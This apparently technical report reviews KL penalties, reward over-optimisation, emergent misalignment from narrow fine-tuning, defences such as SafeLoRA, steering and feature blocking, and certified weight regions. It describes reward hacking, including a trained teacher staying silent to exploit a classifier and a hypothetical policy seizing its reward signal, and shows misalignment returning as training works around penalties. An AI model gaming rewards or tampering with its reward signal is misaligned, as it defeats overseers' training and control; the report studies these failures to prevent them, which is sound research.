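A ratio limit restricts good responses as much as bad ones. If the reference policy writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts, a limit of e^10 keeps the trained policy's chance of writing it to at most about 0.002%. But finding such a response takes many samples even without the limit. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) gave a lower bound on how many responses an algorithm must sample to learn the optimal policy, for a simple class of policies. In the worst case, it must sample at least roughly as many as the largest ratio between the optimal and reference policies' probabilities for a response, or exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward, whichever is smaller.

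Ratio limits also compound over successive actions. If an assistant takes three actions and each may become 100 times as likely, the whole sequence may become a million times as likely. A limit on a long task therefore has to apply to the whole sequence, not just to each action.

### Over-optimisation and the tails of the reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a policy is trained to maximise an imperfect reward. They used one reward function as the true reward and a simpler one as its proxy, and the two agreed closely on responses from the reference policy. As training against the proxy increased the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This fall is called over-optimisation.

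Kwa and colleagues asked when a KL penalty can prevent a policy from exploiting errors in its proxy reward. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and their answer depends on how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential.

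Their first theorem says that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an expected reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. In an invented example, the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t of at least 1, so its average is 1.5. A second policy raises the probability of exceeding one large value of t to 10/t. Responses above t have an average reward of 1.5t, so they now contribute 15 points to the expected reward, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats when t is 1,000, 0.0024 nats when t is 100,000, and 0.000034 nats when t is ten million.

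This doesn't work in a light-tailed distribution. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), raising it to 10/t would contribute about 10 points to the expected value but add close to 10 nats to the KL, however large t was. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that, for light-tailed distributions, a limit on KL limits the expected value, and that the gain goes to zero as the KL does.

Kwa and colleagues call the combination of these two results catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is light-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while its utility stays about the same as the reference policy's. "Catastrophic" here means only that training achieved nothing useful. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues caution that training might not find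 one.

They also prove that if the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent, and the utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β approaches zero, despite the error.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, though the result for Starling on random sequences was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

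This is reassuring for the models they tested, but the search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10^2000 sequences. The independence assumption is the weaker part of the argument. Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice, because if it held, light-tailed errors would not lead to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility but is large only when utility is close to average. Selecting for very high reward then selects mostly for error, and expected utility returns to average. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

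### When the reference policy is an imitation

In a language model, the reference policy is a prediction of what people would write, whereas this report has so far treated it as behaviour that developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference can remove most of the KL penalty's protection.

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so one policy's divergence from another can be infinite even when both have a small divergence from a third. Suppose a person never deletes a customer's files, and an imitator trained on the person's behaviour deletes them with probability 0.001. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes deletes files and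 the person never does.

The rest of the argument has four premises. First, a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to give some probability to actions that the person would never take, because its data don't rule them out. Second, reinforcement learning can find those actions and amplify them. Third, policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are often simple, meaning that a short program can describe them. An example is "Take control of the reward signal and set it to the maximum." Fourth, an imitator that gives more weight to simple explanations should be especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour.

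Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that weights every possible program, halving the initial weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that predicts the person's actions, another makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so if the second program is 30 bits longer, its weight remains at least 1/2^30 of the first's. Summed over all the programs, this means that adopting the reward-seeking policy after the event adds at most 30 bits of KL divergence, or about 21 nats.

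That penalty doesn't depend on how long the policy then runs, or directly on how much the imitator has learned. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events unseen, so the next new event needs a longer description. That length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

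Their experiment tested part of the argument. A policy built on Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral itself played the student. The reward was a small classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were, and each episode lasted 256 tokens. They first tried the usual fixed penalty but couldn't tune it. Once the policy found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They switched to a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the total KL divergence over an episode, and designed the policy network to enforce it.

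With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher also changed its line spacing to fit more empty turns into the episode. It used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less reliably. Averaged over the episode, the 20-nat budget is only 0.08 nats per token and the 10-nat budget only 0.04. Making the conversation longer without raising the total budget did not reduce the share of empty turns, which stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

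In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated plain Mixtral the better teacher 85% of the time against the 10-nat policy and 89% of the time against the 20-nat policy. It rated the 10-nat policy above the 20-nat one 82% of the time. These figures depend on the judgments of one older model and come from six trained policies, excluding one 10-nat run that was discarded because it had learned too little.

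The experiment supports the premises about imitators better than the premise about reward. Silence was simple and incurred a small KL penalty, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, a policy that is nearly always silent is more than about 10 nats from real people, although it can be within 10 nats of Mixtral. But silence earned a high reward because of a quirk of the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show that high-reward policies are simple in general. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, and no trained network matches it.

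Measuring distance by total variation instead of KL divergence would make things worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference policy perfectly copies a trusted person.

One proposal is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It keeps every model of the person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator takes the first action with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks a human for help with probability 0.2. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability. Any policy whose KL divergence from the imitator is at most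 10 nats is then also within 10 nats of the person, and it never takes an action that the person would never take.

Nobody has built such an imitator for a language model. The exact version would take too much computation. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse substituting a small ensemble of models where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might leave out a plausible model that matters. The method also needs people to answer requests for help, though in theory these requests become rarer. A policy that stays close to human behaviour may also never reach the highest levels of performance.

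### Penalising the states a policy visits

RLHF normally penalises differences between the actions of the policy being trained and those of a reference policy. As in the example of the robot on the ledge, small differences in action can lead to very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise differences in the states each policy visits over time and the actions it takes there.

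One test uses a simulator of insulin treatment, in which the true reward reflects the patient's health but the proxy reward emphasises the cost of insulin. A policy can give doses close to the reference policy's but slightly too small each time, until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. This barely increases a penalty on actions but increases a penalty on visited states much more.

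They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the expected probability ratio under the new policy, minus 1. It averages the ratio instead of its logarithm, so it grows much faster when the new policy does something rare. A χ² limit of 10 keeps the probability of the one-in-a-million event below about 0.32%. The limit also blocks the heavy-tailed trick whenever the reward has a finite variance, because the expected reward can rise by at most the square root of the product of χ² and that variance. In the example above, the variance is 0.75, so gaining 15 points would need a χ² of about 300.

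Their main theorem assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may have got worse. The designer has to estimate r, which is hard when the true reward is unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can give such a bound in general.

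In the insulin simulator, the reference policy scored −72.6 on the true reward (in thousands of points), and a policy trained on the proxy with no penalty scored −599. The best KL penalty on actions raised the score to −73.4, no better than the reference policy. The best chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. But both results use the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer without access to the true reward would have to guess. The chi-squared method also relies on an extra network to estimate how often each policy visits each state.

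For single chat responses, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the whole response counts as one action. The chat test by Laidlaw and colleagues could therefore compare only the choice of divergence, which made little difference. Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 for training with no penalty. They expected the two kinds of penalty to differ once developers trained language models on long conversations and tool use.

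### Which recipes still use the penalty

Many recipes for training reasoning models now set β to zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, calls this common practice and cites GLM-4.5, another open model, as a precedent. It reports that removing the KL term lets the policy change more freely and didn't lead to over-optimisation or unstable training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also lists a KL coefficient of zero. *Learning When to Think* (2026) drops the term because its method needs the model to learn behaviour that the starting model rarely shows, such as stopping its reasoning early.

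*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the clearest argument for dropping the KL penalty. RLHF needs the penalty because its reward model is trained on the reference policy's responses and becomes less reliable as the learning policy's responses move away from them. This reason doesn't apply when a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, because the program stays accurate however the policy changes. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference policy during training.

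That argument doesn't cover every training recipe. Olmo 3's training also included open-ended chat, where another language model scored the responses without a correct answer to compare them against. Even a correct check covers only what it tests. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out, the objective contains no reference to the starting model when β is zero, so it rates two policies that pass the same tests equally, however much they differ elsewhere. Clipping still restrains each update, but its limits restart with every update, so the changes can add up.

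DeepSeek kept the penalty when training DeepSeek-V3.2, using the corrected estimate, but varied its strength by subject. It found that a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics. *APO* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, found a similar trade-off. Without the penalty, the model learned faster on reasoning tasks, but its performance later declined. With the penalty, it gained less on reasoning but did consistently better on general tests. The study's method therefore adjusts the strength of the penalty to the difficulty of each problem. The penalty's benefit to general skills in this study contrasts with the weak effect on retention that Chen and colleagues and Luo and colleagues measured, so its value probably depends on the model and the task.

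Developers have better reason to keep the penalty when the reward is easy to exploit. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses a KL coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded programming models for their own confidence, which a model can raise without writing better code. This led to collapse, which a coefficient of 0.005 slowed in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

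Some KL terms in recent recipes aren't anchors of this kind. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without its KL term when rewards came only at the end of a task. However, that term measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest data, so it limited only the size of each update.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses KL divergence to combine specialist models into one. DeepSeek first trains each specialist with GRPO in a subject such as mathematics or programming. It then trains the final model to minimise a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten of these teachers, measured on text that the final model writes. This stage replaces the mixed reinforcement learning used in the previous version. Reinforcement learning has already moved each specialist away from the model it started from. Because KL divergence has no triangle inequality, keeping the final model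 close to the specialists doesn't limit its divergence from that starting model.

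## Weight limits and output penalties compared in language-model fine-tuning

Developers can add a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning as well as to reinforcement learning. Much supervised fine-tuning already restricts the weights by training a small adapter instead of the whole model. Researchers have compared how well these and several other limits prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly.

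### What a low-rank adapter limits

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds a trainable correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

new W = W + s · BA

Here, s is a fixed scale, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. A rank-32 correction to it has 256,000 adjustable numbers, and a rank-1 correction has 8,000.

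With rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the correction changes the layer's output by s·(a·x)·b. The change always lies along b, and only its size and sign depend on the input. But b is learned, and nothing limits the lengths of a and b. Multiplying an admissible rank-1 correction by a million gives another admissible correction. LoRA therefore limits the directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can change or how the change affects behaviour.

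### Emergent misalignment from small adapters

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) credits them with discovering this problem. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that it occurred in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of those from the newer GPT-4.1.

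A very small adapter can produce emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2025 that induced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, using rank-1 adapters in only a few layers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* with a single rank-1 adapter in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. They looked for a warning sign in the adapter's weights, such as a sudden turn in the direction of training. They saw such a turn around step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers.

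Restricting the weights more tightly can make misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, once with low-rank adapters and once by updating every weight. The adapter version gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully trained version. They also compared the shift in each model's activations with a "persona" direction that separates misaligned from aligned responses. The rank-1 adapter moved the activations slightly towards misalignment (cosine +0.17), while full training moved them slightly away (cosine −0.10).

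With 800 responses per model, those rates correspond to about 27 misaligned answers for one model and 2 for the other. The two methods also used different learning rates. Full training does not always prevent misalignment, since a model fully trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers about 24% of the time. The comparison does show that a smaller set of permitted changes can still include harmful ones, and that training may be more likely to find them within that smaller set.

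### Why a norm limit can favour the broad change

An engineer could also limit the size, or norm, of the correction, but this can backfire. Suppose a model answers each question either soundly or harmfully, and one layer sets the log-odds of a sound answer. The log-odds start at 5, so 99.3% of answers are sound. The first of the layer's two input components is 1 for every question, and the second is 0.5 for medical questions and 0 for all others. An adapter with weights (a₁, a₂) adds a₁ to the log-odds for every question and another 0.5·a₂ for medical questions.

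Training on bad medical advice now has to lower the medical log-odds by 10. The weights (0, −20), with norm 20, do this without affecting other questions. The weights (−8, −4), with norm only 8.9, also do it, but they make 95% of the answers to other questions harmful as well. A norm limit of 10 would therefore rule out the narrow change and permit the broad one. Within that limit, the weights that fully fit the medical task with the least harm elsewhere are (−6, −8), and they still make 73% of other answers harmful. A much tighter limit would reduce the harm but also prevent the model from learning the task.

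Some evidence suggests that real models resemble this example. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models to give bad medical advice while a KL penalty preserved their behaviour in other domains. The models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The team trained narrow and broad versions with rank-1 adapters, rank-32 adapters and steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's internal activations. The broad versions had lower loss on the medical training data, even after accounting for norm. This suggests that a norm limit would favour broad misalignment, although the team didn't test such a limit directly in this comparison.

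Drake and Eberstadt's tests of full training on insecure code included a penalty on squared distance from the starting weights. They concluded that misalignment stayed narrow because of the update's rank structure, not its norm. So the norm may matter when choosing between two adapters of the same rank, but may not explain the difference between adapters and full training.

The narrow and broad rank-1 adapters of Turner and colleagues also show that satisfying a weight limit doesn't determine how a model behaves. Both adapters met the same rank limit, and training produced the narrow one because of the output penalty. When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned. The penalty had kept training away from the broad solution, but the rest of the training objective still favored it.

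### Four defences on the same data

Kaczér and colleagues made the most direct comparison of weight limits with output penalties. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to prevent broad misalignment without blocking legitimate learning. The first version of their paper tested four methods.

- The KL penalty discouraged departures from the original model's predictions on the customer's own training data. This differs from the penalty that Turner and colleagues used, which covered other domains.
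- LDIFS penalised the squared distance between the old and new models' internal activations, measured at every fifth layer.
- SafeLoRA changed the adapter's weights after training, using the difference between the aligned model and its unaligned predecessor.
- Interleaving mixed general examples of safe, helpful answers into the training data. The main test used an extra 5%.

For each weight matrix, SafeLoRA computes the difference V between the aligned and unaligned models, then forms C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It multiplies an adapter matrix by C if the cosine similarity between the original and multiplied versions is below a threshold. A higher threshold alters more of the adapter.

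SafeLoRA describes this step as a projection, but the result need not be the nearest point in any permitted set. If V is a two-by-two diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, C is diagonal with entries of about 1.79 and 0.45, so it enlarges one part of the update and shrinks the other. An exact projection onto the directions that V spans would change nothing here, because V spans them all. The method also assumes that the weight changes made during alignment identify what is safe, and the calculation does not test this assumption.

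Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table averages the results over these four datasets, except in the last column. A high value in the third column of figures means the model learned the narrow harmful task it was trained on, so an ideal defence would keep that value high while lowering the one in the first column. The last column averages results over three levels of difficulty from separate training on harmless arithmetic with redefined symbols, such as plus and times swapped.

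| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Harmful in the trained subject | Correct on redefined arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8% | 3.3% | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| Interleaving, 5% | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 34.4% |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but it also halved the narrow behaviour and stopped the model from learning the new arithmetic. Interleaving preserved both kinds of learning but left the answers as incoherent as before. But the KL penalty did not always obstruct harmless learning. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty probably conflicts more with the arithmetic task because that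 task requires answers that the original model treats as wrong.

### How tuning changes the comparison

The table shows each method at only one strength, and the ranking depends on which strength is chosen. SafeLoRA at its highest threshold cut general misalignment to 1.7%, close to the KL penalty's 1.6%, although it looks much weaker in the table. That setting also reduced harmful answers in the trained subject to 7.6%, compared with 19.2% under the KL penalty, so the weight method lost more of the intended learning than the output penalty did for about the same protection.

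LDIFS barely changed either general misalignment or learning in the trained subject across a hundredfold range of strengths. The penalty may have been too weak throughout, so these runs don't show whether a stronger limit on activations would work.

No single KL strength suited every dataset. In the model trained on insecure code, a coefficient of 0.03 reduced general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5%, while the narrow behaviour fell only from 51.6% to 50.2%. The same coefficient left general misalignment at 10.3% after medical training and 19.4% after legal training. A provider would have to choose the coefficient before knowing what kind of data a customer will upload.

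The choice of data for the KL penalty matters at least as much. A penalty computed on the customer's own data opposes the behaviour the customer wants the model to learn. In the invented medical example, allowing only half the shift on medical questions also halves the smallest-norm adapter's effect on other questions, so the penalty protects those answers by making the model learn less. A penalty computed on non-medical questions would instead push a₁ towards zero and leave a₂ free, which is the narrow solution, but the provider has to supply those questions.

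### Steering and better safe examples

The 2026 version of the study, which Kaczér and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, replaced SafeLoRA with preventative steering. This method adds a vector associated with "evil" behaviour to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The vector supplies some of the shift towards misalignment that the harmful data would otherwise train into the weights.

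At the strongest setting, steering reduced average general misalignment to 0.8%. The model kept nearly all the narrow behaviour after code training, but after legal training, its harmful answers to legal questions fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. Steering also raised the score on the Faroese questions from 40.7% to 48.9%, averaged over five runs. Kaczér and colleagues don't know why, though they suggest that the vector may have reduced overfitting.

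The direction of steering matters. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the misaligned persona, the rate of broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. The increase occurred with all three random seeds, while steering in random directions caused no increase. One plausible reason is that training adjusted the weights to offset the steering, and this adjustment remained after the steering stopped.

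The best overall results in the 2026 version came from choosing the safe examples more carefully. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate with an aligned model and with deliberately misaligned ones, filtered out refusals, and favoured examples that were much less predictable to the misaligned models than to the aligned one. Adding 5% of these examples cut average general misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.0%, without reducing learning in the trained subject. Incoherence fell to 13.4%, lower than with ordinary interleaving but far above the 1.3% with the KL penalty.

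The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, needed more safe data. With 5% selected safe examples, it still gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, and raising the share to 20% reduced this to 0.8%. At 20%, safe examples written by the model itself kept incoherence below 1% after code, legal and medical training, compared with about 7% for the original safe dataset. This fits the earlier finding by Marek and colleagues that a model can retain its old skills by training on text it generated itself.

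Each result in the main comparison tables comes from a single run, so small differences between methods may be noise. For the larger model trained on medical data with 5% ordinary interleaving, the paper's two versions report 7.1% and 11.3% general misalignment, a gap wider than many of the differences between methods.

### Blocking internal features

Neither a weight limit nor a KL penalty identifies what inside the model causes broad misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to constrain the cause directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

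To find the relevant features, they first compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after training on incorrect financial advice. For each of the features whose average activity had changed most, they tested whether strengthening the change in the original model induced misalignment and whether reversing it in the misaligned model reduced misalignment. Of the features that didn't make the answers too incoherent, they kept the 20 with the strongest effects.

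They then trained the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

max(0, new activity − original activity)²

If a feature's original activity is 0.5, an increase to 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.09, while a fall to 0.3 gives none. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies only to decreases. The penalty therefore allows any change that doesn't move these features in the harmful direction, unlike LDIFS, which penalises every change in the activations it measures.

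Without the penalty, 40% of the financial model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% and a strong one to 2.8%, but with the strong penalty 12% of answers were incoherent. When all the layers after the penalized layer were frozen, the penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its original level.

Penalising the same 20 features also worked in other domains. With one fixed penalty strength, it reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of harmful training data. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4% in relative terms. Penalising random features gave no such benefit, so the effect depended on choosing the right features.

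Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their method with a KL penalty, preventative steering, steering at run time, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model is less likely to show it unprompted. They varied each method's strength, which makes the comparison fairer than one at a single setting. *BLOCK-EM* gave the best trade-off between preventing general misalignment and learning the trained task. But it also used more information, because finding the features requires training a misaligned model first.

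The protection weakened with more training. The main results come from one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued for further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Three experiments helped to explain why:

- They froze the layers after the penalty, but misalignment still returned, so those layers weren't needed to get around it.
- They replaced the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's as it wrote each token. This eliminated the misalignment, which places its cause at that layer or earlier.
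- They repeated the search for harmful features and found new ones in the same layer. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

The most likely explanation is that training raised other features with a similar effect. Suppose harmful output depends on 3f + g, where f and g are two features. Training would normally raise f first, because it has three times the effect. If a penalty holds f down, training can produce the same output by raising g three times as much. Penalizing a fixed list of features may therefore protect a model through one short round of fine-tuning but fail to bound a policy that keeps learning.

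### How questions and judges affect the scores

All these rates depend on a second language model, which typically scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer then counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence, so a defence can lower the misalignment rate by making a model incoherent. With the weakest steering in the 2026 tests by Kaczér and colleagues, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.7% of the time, but 55% of its answers to general questions were incoherent.

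The misalignment rate depends on which answers are counted. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated an earlier insecure-code experiment, they found misalignment in 6.6% of coherent answers, or 4.8% of all answers. Their judge seems to have been consistent, since it agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of 678 responses, but this comparison would miss any errors that both judges made.

Measured misalignment also depends on the test questions. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful data in three subjects and four tasks: advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. It also appeared more often in answers to open-ended questions, which leave more room for a response that is both harmful and coherent. A defence tested only on requests for advice could therefore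 look better or worse than it would across a model's full range of uses.

A standard test of harmful requests can miss misalignment. Rao and colleagues found no strong signal on StrongReject, a set of questions designed to elicit forbidden answers, even though the same models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. They also found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and then to resist further harmful training. Most of this apparent recovery disappeared once they matched the lengths of the safe and harmful answers. Anyone comparing sets of safe examples should therefore check that the sets don't also differ in length or style.

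A low misalignment score from a small sample doesn't rule out rare misaligned responses. Rao and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of eight questions. If none of those 400 responses were misaligned, the true rate could still be up to about 0.7% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a widely used model could give thousands of harmful answers a day.

Output penalties also depend on a safe reference model. Askin and colleagues had misaligned teachers supervise initially aligned students on harmless prompts. Misalignment spread even when the students wrote all the text and the teachers only supplied probabilities for its tokens, and it spread more strongly this way than when the students imitated the teachers' answers. Keeping a model close to a misaligned reference can therefore make it misaligned too, even if the text used to measure the distance looks harmless.

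## Regions of weights certified by computation

Researchers judged the fine-tuning defences by sampling answers from one trained model at a time. A certified region is a set of weights that a computation has proved all meet a specification, as premise 2 of the argument in the first section requires. Any learning rule can then propose any update, and projecting the updated weights back into the region keeps the specification satisfied without a new test.

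### Passing intervals through a network

A region contains infinitely many weight settings, so nobody can test them one by one. Interval bound propagation covers them all at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, suppose the network f(x) = w2 · max(0, w1·x) receives x = 1, with w1 between 0.9 and 1.1 and w2 between 1.8 and 2.2. The hidden value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the ReLU leaves that range unchanged. Multiplying by w2 gives an output between 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 and 1.1 × 2.2 = 2.42. If the specification requires an output between 1.5 and 2.5 at x = 1, every weight setting in the region meets it.

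When a range includes negative numbers, the smallest product may come from a different pair of endpoints, so the calculation tries all four pairs. Software often uses a faster formula based on midpoints and half-widths, which gives a slightly wider range here, from 1.58 to 2.42. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula and reports that it takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

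The final range contains every output that the permitted weights can produce, but it may also contain outputs that none of them can. Suppose two layers without ReLUs act on numbers p and q, each between 0.9 and 1.1. The first layer computes their sum and difference, and the second adds these two results and halves the total, which recovers p. The sum lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the difference between −0.2 and 0.2, so the calculated range for p is 0.8 to 1.2, twice as wide as the true one. This happens because interval arithmetic treats the sum and the difference as independent, although both depend on p and q. If the second layer also recovers q in the same way, ten such pairs of layers leave both numbers unchanged but widen their calculated ranges by a factor of 1,024.

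Depth also widens the true range of outputs, as the earlier chains of ten and fifty weights showed. The interval calculation is exact for those chains, so a better method would not give a narrower range. To keep the output from rising by more than 10%, each weight could rise by only about 1% in the ten-layer chain and 0.2% in the fifty-layer one.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that finding the exact range is hard even for networks with no ReLUs. With fixed weights, such a network is a linear function of its input, and standard methods find the worst input quickly. When the weights can vary, the equations contain products of unknowns, because weights in later layers multiply values that depend on weights in earlier ones. Wurm proves that deciding whether some setting of the weights in a box gives a particular output is then as hard as deciding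 whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

The result still holds for narrower boxes, even when the permitted widths shrink as any fixed power of the number of weights. It requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in networks that scan an image with the same filter. Wurm leaves open the cases where each weight appears only once and where only one weight varies. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier, but they help explain why practical methods use ranges that are too wide.

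### Early boxes of safe weights

Anisimov and colleagues credit work on Bayesian neural networks with introducing the certification of regions of weights. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting, so an engineer may want to know how likely a randomly drawn network is to be safe. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculated a lower limit on that probability. They drew a weight setting, built a box around it, and passed the box through the network together with a region of inputs. They kept the box if every possible output met the specification. After thousands of draws, they merged overlapping boxes and added up their probabilities.

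If the weights are independent, a box's probability is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls within its interval, so a large network needs wide intervals. With a million normally distributed weights, a box that holds 90% of the probability has to extend about 5.3 standard deviations on either side of each mean.

One test used a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. Wicker and colleagues proved that a randomly drawn network had at least a 97.4% probability of advising descent in every encounter in a specified set. They also tried linear bound propagation, which bounds each value between two straight-line functions instead of two constants and so keeps some of the information that intervals lose. This raised the guaranteed probability to 98.0%, but took 723 seconds instead of 136. In tests on handwritten digits, they let every pixel change by up to 0.025 for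 networks with one hidden layer, but by only 0.001 for networks with two.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), also looks for boxes in which every network fails the specification. Subtracting their probability from 1 gives an upper limit on the chance of safety.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) limits learning by confining a network's weights to boxes. Its method, InterContiNet, gives each task a box inside the previous task's box. It first trains the centre of the new box on the new task, keeping it inside the old box. It then makes the new box as wide as the old one allows and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy within it reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy. In one test, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. With the share set at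 95%, its accuracy on that task's training examples could never fall below about 90.5%, whatever it learned later.

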